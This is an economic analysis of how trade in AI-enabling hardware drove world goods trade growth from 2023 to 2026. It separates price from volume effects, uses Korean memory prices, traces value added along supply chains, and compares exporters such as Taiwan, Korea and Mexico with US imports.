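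The long list would give an even higher share for early 2026. In July the WTO reported that trade in AI-enabling products had risen by over 40% in the first quarter and all goods trade by 11%, according to Xinhua. If those products started from the long list's share of about 15%, they contributed 6 of the 11 percentage points of growth, or 55%. The WTO was most likely still using the long list in July, because if the 40% and October's 67% covered the same goods, trade in them would have had to grow by more than 90% in the second quarter.

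Estimates of growth in total goods trade also vary by source. UNCTAD (2026) put it at about 12.5% for that quarter, while the WTO put it at 11%. A contribution of 6 percentage points is 48% of UNCTAD's figure and 55% of the WTO's.

### Why figures for 2026 don't describe 2023 to 2025

AI-enabling goods accounted for 40% to 45% of the rise in goods trade between 2023 and 2025, which is close to the 47% by coincidence. They contributed 1.4 percentage points to growth in 2024, 3.0 in 2025 and nearly 7 in the first half of 2026. Their share of growth stayed in the same range only because the rest of trade also grew faster, and in 2026 a good part of that faster growth came from higher oil prices.

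Using the 2026 share of trade causes a much larger error. On the short list, AI-enabling goods rose from 7.6% of goods trade in 2023 to almost 15% in the first half of 2026. Putting 14.8% into the formula as the starting share, with growth of 52%, gives a contribution of 7.7 percentage points, or 79% of the rise in goods trade, which is about twice the correct figure.

The mix of goods also changed. Trade in electronic components grew 51% in the first half of 2026, after growing 12% in 2025, according to the figures Staiger gave 冯. Chips lowered the average growth of technology goods in 2024 and 2025, though someone looking only at 2026 would think they had raised it.

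In March 2026, with nearly all the data for 2025 in hand, Staiger's team assumed that growth in AI-enabling goods would slow as the market filled up. In October, he told reporters that the strength of that growth had surprised them (quoted in Keaten's story). UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* (2026) forecasts that global trade will reach about $41 trillion in 2026, up more than $5 trillion in one year, compared with a rise of about $3.85 trillion, including services, from 2023 to 2025.

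## Higher prices or more hardware

Between 2023 and 2025, roughly four-fifths of the growth in trade in AI-enabling goods probably came from more hardware, and the rest from higher prices. In the first half of 2026, the split was closer to half and half, because memory chips had become far more expensive. Both splits are estimates, since no institution seems to publish a world volume series for these goods.

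The split between price and quantity matters because the 8.3% appears to be growth in trade volume, while the estimates of AI's contribution to trade growth are all in dollars. Johanna Hill, a deputy director-general of the WTO, told Yicai that dollar figures give a more detailed picture of trade in individual products. Anyone measuring the growth in trade in chips and servers therefore has to start with dollar figures and estimate how much of the growth came from higher prices.

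### One server at two memory prices

Suppose the memory in the small hypothetical server from earlier, whose parts cross a border four times, doubles in price from $4,000 to $8,000, and every later seller passes on the extra $4,000.

| Shipment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Packaged processor | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Board | $25,000 | $29,000 |
| Finished server | $30,000 | $34,000 |
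| Recorded trade | $79,000 | $95,000 |

Trade value rises 20%. The same four shipments cross the same borders, so volume does not change and prices rise 20% on average (1.20 ÷ 1.20 = 1). The final buyer pays only 13% more. Trade value rises more than the final price because customs offices record the more expensive memory four times.

Volume stays flat in the statistics only if the price index captures all four price increases. If the index includes the increase for memory but misses the one for the board, the board's extra $4,000 appears as additional volume.

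### Prices in world goods trade

For goods trade as a whole, the WTO's value and volume figures imply these changes in average dollar prices:

| Period | Value | Volume | Implied price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.4% | 2.7% | −0.3% |
| 2025 | 7.2% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 9.8% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| First half of 2026 | 15% | 3.5% | 11% |

Higher volume accounted for about 70% of the growth in value from 2023 to 2025, but about a quarter in the first half of 2026. The change began during 2025. In the first half of that year, value rose 6% and volume 4.9%, according to WTO figures on the industry site Alchempro, so prices rose only about 1%. Most of the year's price increase must have come in the second half.

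These averages don't show what happened to hardware prices. Fuel became cheaper in both 2024 and 2025, which could have hidden a rise in chip prices.

### Memory prices since 2023

South Korea has some of the most useful data on chip prices, because its companies make much of the world's memory and its central bank, the Bank of Korea, calculates monthly indexes of export prices, values and volumes.

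The starting year, 2023, was a bad one for memory makers. In September, the value of Korean exports was 4.8% lower than a year earlier, the twelfth fall in a row, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Value Index Declines for One Year Due to Weak Semiconductor Prices*. The value of chip exports fell 13.8%, while the volume of all exports rose 1%. Asia Business Daily's *November Export Conditions Continue Uptrend Amid Semiconductor Industry Improvement* reports that by November export volume was up 11.3% and value 7.4%. Export prices were therefore still about 3.5% lower than a year earlier.

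Memory prices recovered in the first half of 2024, though prices for ordinary types slipped again toward the end of the year. Some of the growth in the dollar value of chip trade after 2023 therefore came from prices returning to more normal levels.

The surge came late in 2025, so it had a limited effect on the annual total. Korean export prices in won rose by less than 1% a month from July to September, then by 4.1% in October and 3.5% in November, according to Financial News' *Semiconductors and precious metals surge, pushing export and import prices higher* (2026). In November they were 7.0% higher than a year earlier, after declines until September (Trading Economics' *South Korea Export Prices Rise for 2nd Month*). Chips made up about 26% of Korean exports that autumn. If they had caused the whole 7.0% rise, chip prices would have been about 27% higher than a year earlier, or more if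 other export prices had fallen.

The Dutch bank ING noted at the time that major chipmakers had already filled their order books for 2026 and expected memory prices to stay strong. Memory prices then rose much further. SBS Star's *Semiconductor Demand Drives Export Prices Up for 11th Consecutive Month* (2026) reports that Korean export prices in May 2026 were 46.9% higher than a year earlier. In that month, DRAM, the working memory of computers, rose 7.6% and flash memory, used for storage, rose 19.5%. 홍 (2026) reports in *10월 수출물가 상승 전환⋯환율·유가 하락에 수입물가 ↓* that chip prices were still rising in October, by 3.7% on the month.

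The October figures allow a direct split. The value of Korean exports was 107.6% higher than a year earlier and the volume 43.9% higher:

2.076 ÷ 1.439 = 1.44

Average export prices had therefore risen about 44%, close to the 45.5% the Bank of Korea measured in contract currencies. Prices and quantities each accounted for about half of the growth.

For chips alone, price mattered more than volume. The value of Korea's chip exports rose 259% to $56.4 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $115.3 bil. in Oct. on strong chip sales* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October* (2026) gives the closest volume figure, a 51.2% rise for computers, electronics and optical devices together. If chip volume grew at that rate, chip prices rose about 137% (3.59 ÷ 1.512 = 2.37). If chip volume had doubled, prices would still have risen about 80%.

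Korean factories were also shipping much more. Growth in export volume accelerated from about 20% in July to 43.9% in October, but extra working days inflated the October figure. October had 22 working days in 2026 and 20 in 2025 because the date of the Chuseok harvest holiday shifts from year to year, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea’s October Exports Rise 93.7% as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026). Per working day, volume rose about 31%. The extra days raised value and volume alike, so they don't affect the price calculation. The growth extended beyond memory. The volume of machinery exports rose 38.7%, mostly because of chipmaking equipment, and an official at the bank told reporters that transformers and data-center batteries had raised the volume of electrical equipment, as 홍 reports.

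Korea is an extreme case because it sells so much memory. Memory is only one of several costs for server exporters, so Korean prices overstate the price increase for AI hardware as a whole.

### When a better chip counts as more trade

Processors are harder to measure than memory, because each new model costs more than the last and does far more. Suppose a factory exports 1,000 AI processors in 2023 at $20,000 each, and 1,000 of a newer model in 2025 at $40,000 each. The new model does four times as much work. Trade value has doubled from $20 million to $40 million, but the growth in volume depends on the method:

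| Method | Price change | Volume change |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | +100% | 0% |
| Treat the price gap between the models as a difference in quality | 0% | +100% |
| Measure the price of a given amount of computing | −50% | +300% |

When statisticians have nothing better, they divide customs value by the number or weight of items, which works like the first row. Price surveys often work like the second. The statistician follows the price of one model from month to month and, when a replacement appears, compares the two models' prices while both are on sale. If buyers pay twice as much for the new one, it counts as twice the quantity. Some statistical offices also estimate what buyers pay for speed, memory and other features (hedonic adjustment), which can move the result toward the third row.

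Memory is simpler to measure because statisticians can count gigabytes. But high-bandwidth memory costs several times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so when buyers switch to it, the average price per gigabyte rises even if no seller raises prices.

World trade volume combines figures from many countries, which don't all adjust for quality in the same way. The splits below use the convention in the second row. Under the first, price would account for more of the growth in AI hardware, and under the third, quantities would have grown faster than dollar value.

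### The split before and after 2025

On the WTO's short list, trade in AI-enabling goods grew 52% in dollars between 2023 and 2025. Suppose memory made up a tenth of that trade in 2023, its average price rose by 60% to 100% over the two years, and other hardware prices did not change. Prices for the whole group then rose 6% to 10%, and quantities grew by:

1.52 ÷ 1.06 = 1.43, or 43%

1.52 ÷ 1.10 = 1.38, or 38%

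The long list includes many more goods, so memory's share of it is perhaps half as large. The list's 34% growth in dollars becomes 28% to 30% growth in quantities. The assumptions about memory are guesses, though they allow for fairly large price increases. The assumption about other hardware could be wrong in either direction. Price indexes for computers have usually fallen over time, and if they also fell in these years, quantities grew faster than these estimates.

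Under the contribution formula, these rates mean that AI-enabling goods contributed 2.9 to 3.9 percentage points to the 7.0% growth in the volume of goods trade, depending on the list of goods and the memory price used. Goods were about three-quarters of all trade, so AI-enabling goods contributed about 2.2 to 2.9 points to the 8.3% growth in goods and services together, or roughly a quarter to a third of it. This is somewhat more than the 2 points implied by assuming that AI's share is the same in volume as in dollars. The share is higher in volume because prices also rose in the rest of trade, including gold and services.

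The split between price and quantity can be estimated for the first half of 2026 without guessing at memory prices. AI-enabling goods were about 10.5% of goods trade a year earlier, and their value grew 67%. If all of that growth had been in quantity, it would have added 7 percentage points to the volume of goods trade. Total volume grew only 3.5%, so the volume of everything else would have had to fall by about 4%. That is hard to believe, because even crude oil shipments, at the center of the energy shock, fell by only about 6% worldwide, according to WTO figures in Keaten's story.

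If the volume of other goods stayed flat, AI-enabling goods supplied all of the 3.5 points:

3.5% ÷ 10.5% = 33% growth in quantity

1.67 ÷ 1.33 = 1.25, or 25% growth in price

The quantity of AI-enabling goods rose 25% and their price 34% if other goods grew 1%, or 42% and 18% if other goods shrank 1%. Higher prices therefore probably accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the growth in value, compared with about a fifth between 2023 and 2025. Quantities still grew faster than before, when they took two years to rise 38% to 43% for the same list of goods.

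### UNCTAD's warning about nominal growth

程 reports that UNCTAD's economists warn that strong trade growth in current dollars hides weak volumes. They say it also hides how much of the rise comes from AI products and how unevenly regions share in it.

In October, UNCTAD attributed the higher trade values of 2026 to energy prices, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth expected to slow to 2.6 pct in 2026* (2026). In its December update, UNCTAD also mentioned rising AI component prices. It put the year's growth in goods trade at about 18% in value but only about 4% in volume, according to Das's *Agricultural and traditional manufacturing trade stagnates as AI fuels global trade boom* (2026). These rates imply that average prices rose about 13%.

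UNCTAD was right to put energy first among the causes of higher prices. If the price of AI-enabling goods rose 18% to 34% in the first half of 2026, that increase accounts for only about 2 to 3.5 percentage points of the 11% rise in the average price of traded goods. Fuel, freight, metals and exchange rates account for the rest.

UNCTAD's *Global Trade Continues to Expand Amid Rising Price Pressures* (2026) puts average trade inflation over the past twelve months at 3.4%, while the web article on the same report, UNCTAD's *High-tech goods power global trade amid uncertainty* (2026), puts it at more than 9%. The two figures can both be correct if they compare different periods. Prices rose 3.6% in the first quarter of 2026 and an estimated 5.1% in the second, or 8.9% combined, so a rise of more than 9% fits a comparison of the second quarter with the same quarter of 2025. The 3.4% figure compares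 the average of the last four quarters with the average of the previous four, so it includes the second half of 2025, when prices were more stable.

UNCTAD's quarterly rates also imply a smaller price increase than the WTO's figures do. If prices were flat through 2025, UNCTAD's rates imply that they were about 6% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year before. Goods trade rose 12.5% in value on UNCTAD's July estimate, so volume would have grown about 6%, well above the WTO's 3.5%. However, UNCTAD's second-quarter figures were early estimates, and its December forecast is much closer to the WTO's numbers.

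Growth in trade volume does not look weak in absolute terms. World Bank economists put growth in the volume of goods trade at more than 4% in 2025 and expect more than 5% in 2026. Their index of trade in goods and services (2010 = 100) reaches 173 in 2026, compared with 168 if it had followed its trend since 2010 of roughly 3.3% growth a year. Even UNCTAD's 4% for 2026 is faster than that trend. It is also well above UNCTAD's May forecast that real growth in goods trade would slow from 4.7% in 2025 to between 1.5% and 2.5% in 2026, partly because it expected the AI boom to cool (UNCTAD).

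The warning about comparing dollars with quantities is sound for 2026, when value grew more than four times as fast as volume. It is much weaker for 2023 to 2025, when goods trade grew 9.8% in value and 7.0% in volume. If the 8.3% is a volume figure, it already excludes price increases, so the warning applies only to the dollar estimates of AI's share.

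## Which economies export the hardware and how much of the value they keep

Taiwan and South Korea have gained more than any other economies from exporting AI hardware. China exports more AI-related goods than either of them, but it also imports huge quantities of chips, and Hong Kong and Mexico import much of what they export. Export figures include the cost of imported parts, so they overstate what the exporting economy earns. With those parts subtracted, AI-enabling goods probably accounted for about a third of the growth in goods exports between 2023 and 2025, rather than 40% to 45%.

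### The economies the IMF names

IMF staff estimate in the October *World Economic Outlook* that Korea and Taiwan (which the IMF calls "Taiwan Province of China") supply 62% of net trade (exports minus imports) in AI computing hardware, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). In July, the IMF had listed Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand as the top AI hardware exporters, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026).

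IANS reports that IMF staff expect data center activity and the upturn in the technology cycle to help several Southeast Asian economies. The staff forecast 2026 growth of 8.4% in Vietnam and 5.2% in Malaysia. India is also growing fast, but the IMF attributes its growth to domestic demand and services, so it hardly belongs on a list of AI hardware exporters.

AI demand accelerated sharply in the middle of 2025, according to the *IMF Regional Economic Outlook for Asia and Pacific* (Gehrke, 2026). Buyers wanted advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and servers, and export prices rose relative to import prices in the economies selling them (a terms-of-trade gain). Only the last six months of the 2023 to 2025 period fall within this faster phase, and most of the IMF's striking country figures are for 2026.

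### What each economy sells

Allianz Trade, which insures exporters against unpaid bills, has estimated each economy's share of world exports of AI-related goods, according to The Asset's *AI rewires trade*. The table combines those shares with the nearest available measure of growth. Customs statistics rarely isolate AI hardware, so the growth figures measure different things and are not strictly comparable.

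| Economy | Main products | Share of AI-related exports | Growth from 2023 to 2025 | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Components, network gear, assembled computers | 18% | Nearly 50% (chips) | Hong Kong, rest of Asia |
| Taiwan | AI processors, servers | 12% | 48% (all goods) | United States |
| Hong Kong | Goods made elsewhere | 11% | | Mainland China |
| Singapore | Chips, chipmaking machines, re-exports | 7% | | Rest of Asia |
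| Korea | Memory | 6% | 76% (chips) | China, Taiwan, United States |
| Malaysia | Packaged and tested chips, servers | 4% | | Singapore, United States |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines, wafers, chemicals | 3% | | China, Taiwan, Korea |
| Vietnam | Assembled electronics, packaged chips | 3% or less | Over 75% (computers and electronics) | United States |
| Thailand | Hard drives, circuit boards | 3% or less | | United States |
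| Mexico | Assembled servers | | 62% in 2025 alone | United States |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | | 18% (ASML's sales, in euros) | Taiwan, Korea, China |

The figure for Vietnam and Thailand is an inference. Allianz Trade puts seven Asian economies in the world's top ten, including Japan with 3%, so no Asian economy outside the top ten can have a share above 3%.

Taiwan has the most direct connection to AI. Its largest company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI processors, and other Taiwanese firms, such as Foxconn and Quanta, assemble them into servers. Taiwan's exports of all goods rose from about $432 billion in 2023 to $641 billion in 2025, and servers account for most of the increase. Exports of information and communication products, the group that includes servers, roughly tripled from $83 billion to about $250 billion, while exports of electronic components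 rose by about a quarter. In the WTO's world figures, too, trade in chips grew more slowly than trade in the machines that contain them.

Taiwan's goods exports grew by some $209 billion between 2023 and 2025. Exports to the United States rose from about $76 billion to $198 billion, accounting for $122 billion of that increase. Taiwan supplied under 2% of the world's goods exports in 2023 but about 9% of their growth over the next two years.

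Korea's export record depends almost entirely on memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Its chip exports rose from about $99 billion in 2023 to $142 billion in 2024 and $173 billion in 2025. Over those two years its other exports grew by less than 1%. The 76% rise in chip exports overstates AI's role, though, because 2023 was such a poor year for memory makers. Korea sells much of its ordinary memory to factories in China and Vietnam that make phones and laptops, while much of its high-bandwidth memory goes to packaging plants in Taiwan.

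In 2026 Korea's exports became far more dependent on chips. In October, chip exports reached $56.4 billion and computer exports rose 497% from a year earlier to $5.85 billion, according to Global Times' *What will open the door to $1t export club for S.Korea, others?* (2026). Most of these "computers" are solid-state drives, which are made of memory chips. Korea's total goods exports that month rose 93.7% from a year earlier to $115.3 billion. Chips therefore accounted for 73% of the increase and computers for another 9%. Exports of electrical equipment, which includes transformers and cables for data centers, grew 74%, but to only $2 billion. Global Times expects Korea to become the fourth country to export more than $1 trillion of goods in a year, after China, the United States and Germany.

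China has the largest share because its factories make so many of the circuit boards, power supplies, connectors, optical modules and network switches. Its chip exports, mostly of older designs, rose from about $136 billion in 2023 to around $200 billion in 2025, but it still imported roughly twice that value of chips.

US imports of all goods from China fell 29% in 2025, and China exported more to Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia instead, according to WTO findings reported by eTrade for all, a development partnership led by UNCTAD. According to the IMF, the United States made up for lower imports from China and Canada by importing more from Taiwan, Vietnam and, to a lesser extent, Mexico. Some Chinese components still reach American data centers inside machines assembled in Vietnam or Mexico.

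Southeast Asia does much of the work between the chip factory and the finished server. Malaysia has packaged and tested chips since the 1970s, mainly around Penang, and more recently began assembling servers. Singapore makes memory and other chips, builds chipmaking machines, and re-exports a large volume of goods from its neighbors. Vietnam's exports of computers, electronics and components rose from about $57 billion in 2023 to over $100 billion in 2025, but that total includes laptops and parts for consumer devices. Thailand is a major producer of hard drives, which data centers still use to store large amounts of data cheaply.

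Mexico's hardware exports grew 62% in 2025, the fastest of any major exporter in Allianz Trade's estimates. Taiwanese companies assemble servers in Mexico because the factories are close to American customers and a regional trade agreement exempts most qualifying goods from tariffs. Mexico's exports depend heavily on Taiwan's, since the processors and many of the boards come from Taiwan.

Japan and the Netherlands supply the chip factories. Japanese companies make silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and many kinds of chipmaking machine. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it sells nearly all its machines abroad. Its worldwide sales rose from €27.6 billion in 2023 to €32.7 billion in 2025, much less than the growth in servers. Chipmakers can increase output for some time with machines they already have, and ASML also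 depends on customers who make chips for cars and phones.

### How concentrated the gains are

Gross exports of AI-related goods are concentrated in Asia but spread across several economies there. By Allianz Trade's figures, Asia had 65% of exports, the seven Asian economies in the top ten had 61%, and China, Taiwan and Hong Kong together had 41%. The WTO similarly estimates that Asia accounts for 62% of total trade in AI-enabling goods, according to eTrade for all. The IMF's 62% is a different measure, the share of two economies in net trade.

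Taiwan and Korea account for only 18% of gross exports in Allianz Trade's estimates. Their share is much larger in the IMF's figures, partly because the IMF subtracts imports, which removes goods that only pass through an economy. If a Hong Kong trader imports $100 million of chips and sells them on to the mainland, gross exports rise by $100 million and net exports hardly change. Subtracting imports also turns China from the largest exporter into a net importer. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in which goods are counted. The IMF's term "computing hardware related to AI" suggests a narrow group, mostly processors, memory and servers, whereas Allianz Trade's list seems closer to the WTO's broad one.

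Growth in trade between 2023 and 2025 was more concentrated than gross trade. Trade in AI-enabling goods rose by about $1 trillion. If nearly all of Taiwan's export growth was in these goods, Taiwan supplied about a fifth of the rise. Korean chips supplied about another 7%, which would bring the combined share to more than a quarter, compared with the two economies' 18% share of exports. The WTO's chief economist told 冯 that East and Southeast Asia supplied more than half of the growth in exports of AI-enabling goods in the second quarter of 2026.

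The World Bank economists say the export gains since 2023 are "concentrated in a handful of economies". The Bank had made a similar point in October, when it raised its 2026 growth forecast for East Asia and the Pacific to 4.5%. It said AI-related manufacturing had lifted exports in several economies but warned that the boom was uneven, according to International Business Times' *East Asia Is Getting An AI Export Boost* (2026).

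The IMF expects just 32 economies to account for 95% of the world's growth in 2026, down from 54 in its April forecast, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). This figure measures output, not exports, and AI explains only part of the drop. The war in the Middle East has also pushed several oil and gas producers into deep recessions, which removes them from the group of growing economies.

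Forecast errors separate the AI exporters from everyone else more clearly. Axios reports that in the first quarter of 2026, growth in the four economies the IMF identifies as the top hardware exporters beat its forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. Korea grew at an annualized rate of 7.5%, compared with the IMF's forecast of 1.8%. These gaps show how far the boom exceeded expectations, but not how much growth it caused, because a boom the IMF had fully foreseen would have produced no gap.

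IMF staff want Asian governments to reduce this dependence. According to Morningstar's *Asia's Uneven Economic Resilience Faces Stress Tests, IMF Says* (2026), they argue in the regional outlook that the region's growth rests on a narrow set of drivers.

The IMF's October report describes net trade in AI hardware as rising "exponentially" relative to world output and attributes the change to prices rather than volumes, according to IANS. This finding challenges the estimates above, which attributed only about a fifth of the growth in the dollar value of trade in AI-enabling goods between 2023 and 2025 to prices.

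Both could be right, because the IMF's narrower group gives memory more weight and its data may run into 2026, when memory prices surged. The IMF may also have measured processor prices without adjusting for quality. But its finding is a reason to be less confident in the lower estimate of price growth. If prices and quantities each made up half of the growth in AI-enabling trade, these goods would account for about 1.3 to 1.5 of the 8.3 percentage points, or less than a fifth, instead of a quarter to a third.

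### One chip at three borders

Domestic value added is the part of an export's value that the exporting economy creates. It includes wages, profits, and materials from local suppliers, but not imported parts. An economy that exports $100 of servers containing $80 of imported parts has a domestic value added of $20.

Suppose a Taiwanese factory uses no imported materials and exports an unpackaged AI processor to Malaysia for $10,000. A Malaysian plant packages and tests the processor, which adds $2,000 to its value, and ships it to Mexico. An assembler there builds it into a small server, adding $3,000 of local parts and labor, and sells the server to an American buyer for $15,000.

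| Exporter | Recorded exports | Imported content | Domestic value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Malaysia | $12,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Mexico | $15,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $37,000 | $22,000 | $15,000 |

Customs offices record $37,000 of exports, counting the original $10,000 chip three times. Domestic value added totals $15,000, which equals the price the American buyer pays. Mexico has the largest share of recorded exports (41%) and Taiwan the smallest (27%), but Taiwan contributes 67% of the value added and Mexico 20%.

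In this example, each exporter's net trade in hardware also equals its value added. Taiwan imports nothing and exports $10,000, Malaysia's exports exceed its imports by $2,000, and Mexico's by $3,000. The IMF's 62% for Taiwan and Korea is therefore a better guide to who earns the money than shares of gross exports, but it is still only a rough one, because real exporters also import things that no list of AI hardware includes, such as gas for power stations.

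Mexico's export growth could be misleading in the same way. If the Taiwanese factory doubles the price of the chip to $20,000 and everyone downstream passes on the increase, Mexico's exports rise from $15,000 to $25,000, or by 67%, while its domestic value added stays at $3,000. Some of Mexico's recorded 62% growth in 2025 may have come from Mexican factories handling more expensive processors for much the same fee. They probably also assembled many more servers, but gross exports alone don't show how much of the growth came from each.

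The *ASEAN+3 Regional Economic Outlook 2026* (2026) from AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea, separates direct value-added exports, which cross only one border, from value that moves through longer chains. Mexico's $3,000 is a direct export. Taiwan's $10,000 is what economists call forward participation in a global value chain, because it becomes part of other economies' exports. The $12,000 of foreign content in Mexico's exports is backward participation. AMRO's charts for individual Asian economies end in 2024, before the sharp acceleration in AI demand.

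The domestic share is much higher for exports as a whole than in the example. The OECD estimates that the median share across 41 economies was 74.2% in 2024, up from 71.7% in 2022. Part of the increase probably reflects the growing role of services, which companies tend to buy locally. Electronics usually have a lower domestic share because factories buy so many specialized parts abroad. The share also varies widely along the supply chain. An economy that makes advanced chips keeps most of their price, while one that only assembles servers may keep a small fraction.

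These shares allow a rough correction to AI's part in the growth of trade. Suppose exporters of AI-enabling goods kept 50 cents of each additional dollar on average, and exporters of other goods kept 74 cents. If AI-enabling goods supplied 45% of the rise in gross goods exports, their share of the rise in value added was:

0.45 × 0.50 ÷ (0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.74) = 36%

With the lower estimate of 40%, the result is 31%. The 50-cent figure is an assumption, and at 60 cents the range would be 35% to 40%.

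Domestic value added includes the profits of foreign-owned factories, so it can exceed the income that residents keep. Foreign companies own many of the plants that export this hardware. American firms make hard drives in Thailand and package chips in Malaysia, and Samsung is one of Vietnam's largest exporters. Wages, taxes and payments to local suppliers stay in the economy, but some of the profit goes abroad.

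The largest complication is chip design. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI processors, pays TSMC to manufacture them and sells them for several times the manufacturing cost. When a Taiwanese company exports a server containing Nvidia processors, customs offices record Nvidia's margin as part of the Taiwanese export, although it is American income. Trade figures can therefore overstate Taiwan's earnings from servers, and part of what the United States pays for imported hardware goes to American companies. The size of this effect depends on where Nvidia invoices its customers and on how each statistical office treats companies that own the design but no factory.

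### What Korea and Taiwan pass on to their suppliers

When Korea and Taiwan export more computer, electronic and optical products, value added spreads to nearby manufacturing hubs and to commodity exporters, according to an IMF chart described by 김 (2026) in *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향…"세계경제 하방 리스크, 기술주 변동성 변수*.

Economists normally calculate such spillovers from an input-output table, which lists how much each industry in each economy buys from every other industry. They start with an increase in exports and work backward. The exporter needs inputs from its suppliers, the suppliers need inputs of their own, and so on until the remaining amounts are negligible. If *e* is the list of additional exports and *A* the table of inputs needed per dollar of output, the total output that all economies have to produce is:

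x = e + Ae + A²e + … = (I − A)⁻¹e

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which acts like the number 1 in multiplication. Each industry's gain in value added is its additional output multiplied by the share of that output's value that the industry creates itself.

Take an invented case in which Taiwan exports another $100 of servers. Taiwanese companies add $60 themselves, buy $25 of memory from Korea and $15 of components from China. The Korean memory maker spends $5 of its $25 on Japanese wafers and chemicals and keeps $20. The Chinese supplier spends $3 of its $15 on Chilean copper and keeps $12. Assuming that the Japanese and Chilean companies import nothing, the gains are:

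60 + 20 + 12 + 5 + 3 = 100

Together Taiwan and Korea keep $80, and $20 goes to China, Japan and Chile. Chile gains even though it sells nothing to Taiwan, which is why commodity exporters can benefit from a boom in servers. Fuel exporters probably gain too, because chip factories use a lot of electricity, and Korea and Taiwan generate much of theirs from imported gas and coal.

The IMF found that some of the income counted in Korean and Taiwanese exports goes to suppliers elsewhere, so the boom is less concentrated in those two economies than the export figures suggest. 김's summary gives the direction of this effect but not its size. In the example, a fifth of the value goes to other economies. If the real share were only a twentieth, the summary would still be accurate, but the boom would be nearly as concentrated as the export figures suggest.

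A calculation of this kind also leaves out two groups of economies that gain from AI hardware. It traces the supply chain backward from Korea and Taiwan, so it includes their suppliers of parts and materials but not the economies that work on their chips afterward. Malaysian packaging plants and Mexican server assemblers, for example, earn their fees through their own countries' exports. The second group is economies that sell chipmaking machines, which input-output tables usually treat as investment and not as inputs. The spillovers would then include Japan's wafers and chemicals but not its chipmaking machines, or a Dutch lithography machine that a chip factory bought to fill AI orders.

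### The boost to growth in Asia

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only value added, so estimates of AI's effect on GDP growth avoid repeated counting. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said in Bangkok in October 2026 that the AI investment boom could raise growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in Asia's advanced economies and by 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones, according to Reuters' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026). She called the boom a "demand shock, an investment shock" and included Thailand among the suppliers that benefit.

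Gehrke reports that the IMF expects Asia and the Pacific to grow 4.8% in 2026. If AI contributes around half a percentage point, it accounts for about a tenth of the region's growth. That is far less than AI's share of the growth in trade, because most Asian output is not exported and hardware exports are a small part of most economies in the region.

Georgieva's ranges could describe either uncertainty about the average or differences between economies. The first seems more likely, because one percentage point seems too small for the largest exporters. The IMF forecasts that Taiwan's economy will grow 10.7% in 2026, after 8.8% in 2025, and an advanced economy seems unlikely to grow that fast if AI added only one point. The group of advanced Asian economies also includes Japan and Australia, which are large and depend much less on AI exports, so they would lower the group's average.

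Exports and growth can be only loosely connected, as they were in Korea in 2025. Its chip exports rose by about 22%, but its economy grew only 1.1%, partly because construction and consumer spending were weak. The IMF forecasts 3.3% growth for 2026 because it expects foreign demand for chips to outweigh the damage from the war. That increase of 2.2 points is more than twice the top of Georgieva's range, though some of it is a recovery from a poor year.

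Real GDP growth, like trade volume, leaves out price changes, so it also misses much of what Korea has gained from higher memory prices. That gain shows up in Korea's current account surplus, which is roughly what the country earns from the rest of the world minus what it pays. Although imported energy became more expensive in 2026, the IMF expects the surplus to jump from 6.5% of GDP in 2025 to 18.8% in 2026, as 김 reports.

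Taiwan's economy is growing much faster than Korea's, but the IMF expects its surplus to rise by less, from 20.0% to 22.0% of GDP. This fits what the two economies sell. Korea mostly sells memory, whose price has soared, while Taiwan sells more and more servers and has to buy memory to put in them.

Forecasters disagree about how long Taiwan's rapid growth will last. For 2027, the IMF forecasts growth of 4.3%, the Asian Development Bank 5%, and Taiwan's own statistics office 6.04%. 김 interprets the IMF's lower forecast as a sign that it expects Taiwan's growth to return to normal quickly. The IMF is more optimistic than the Asian Development Bank about Korea, forecasting 2.8% growth in 2027 compared with 2.3%.

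## Which economies import the hardware

The United States probably buys more AI hardware than all other economies together. Its imports of computers and computer parts rose from roughly $140 billion in 2023 to $359 billion in 2025, accounting for more than 60% of the growth in its total imports. China, Mexico, Malaysia and Taiwan also import a lot of hardware, but much of it is parts for their own exports. Final demand is therefore more concentrated than supply, although import totals don't show this.

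### US imports from 2023 to 2025

All figures are in billions of dollars, and those for individual economies cover all goods.

| US imports | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goods | 3,105 | 3,293 | 3,452 |
| Computers, peripherals and parts | about 140 | about 200 | 359 |
| From Taiwan | 88 | 116 | 201 |
| From Vietnam | 114 | 137 | 194 |
| From Mexico | 475 | 506 | 535 |
| From China | 427 | 439 | 308 |

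The 2025 figure for computers is the average of four quarters in *Imports of goods*, a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis series that gives each quarter's imports at an annual rate (the total for a year at that quarter's pace). The rate nearly doubled from $226 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $436 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The series includes laptops and office computers, but those are unlikely to explain a jump of that size.

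U.S. goods imports rose by $347 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026). Imports from Taiwan rose by $113 billion, about a third of that amount. Imports from Mexico, Taiwan and Vietnam all set records in 2025 (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). Computers, computer accessories and telecommunications equipment led that year's increase (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

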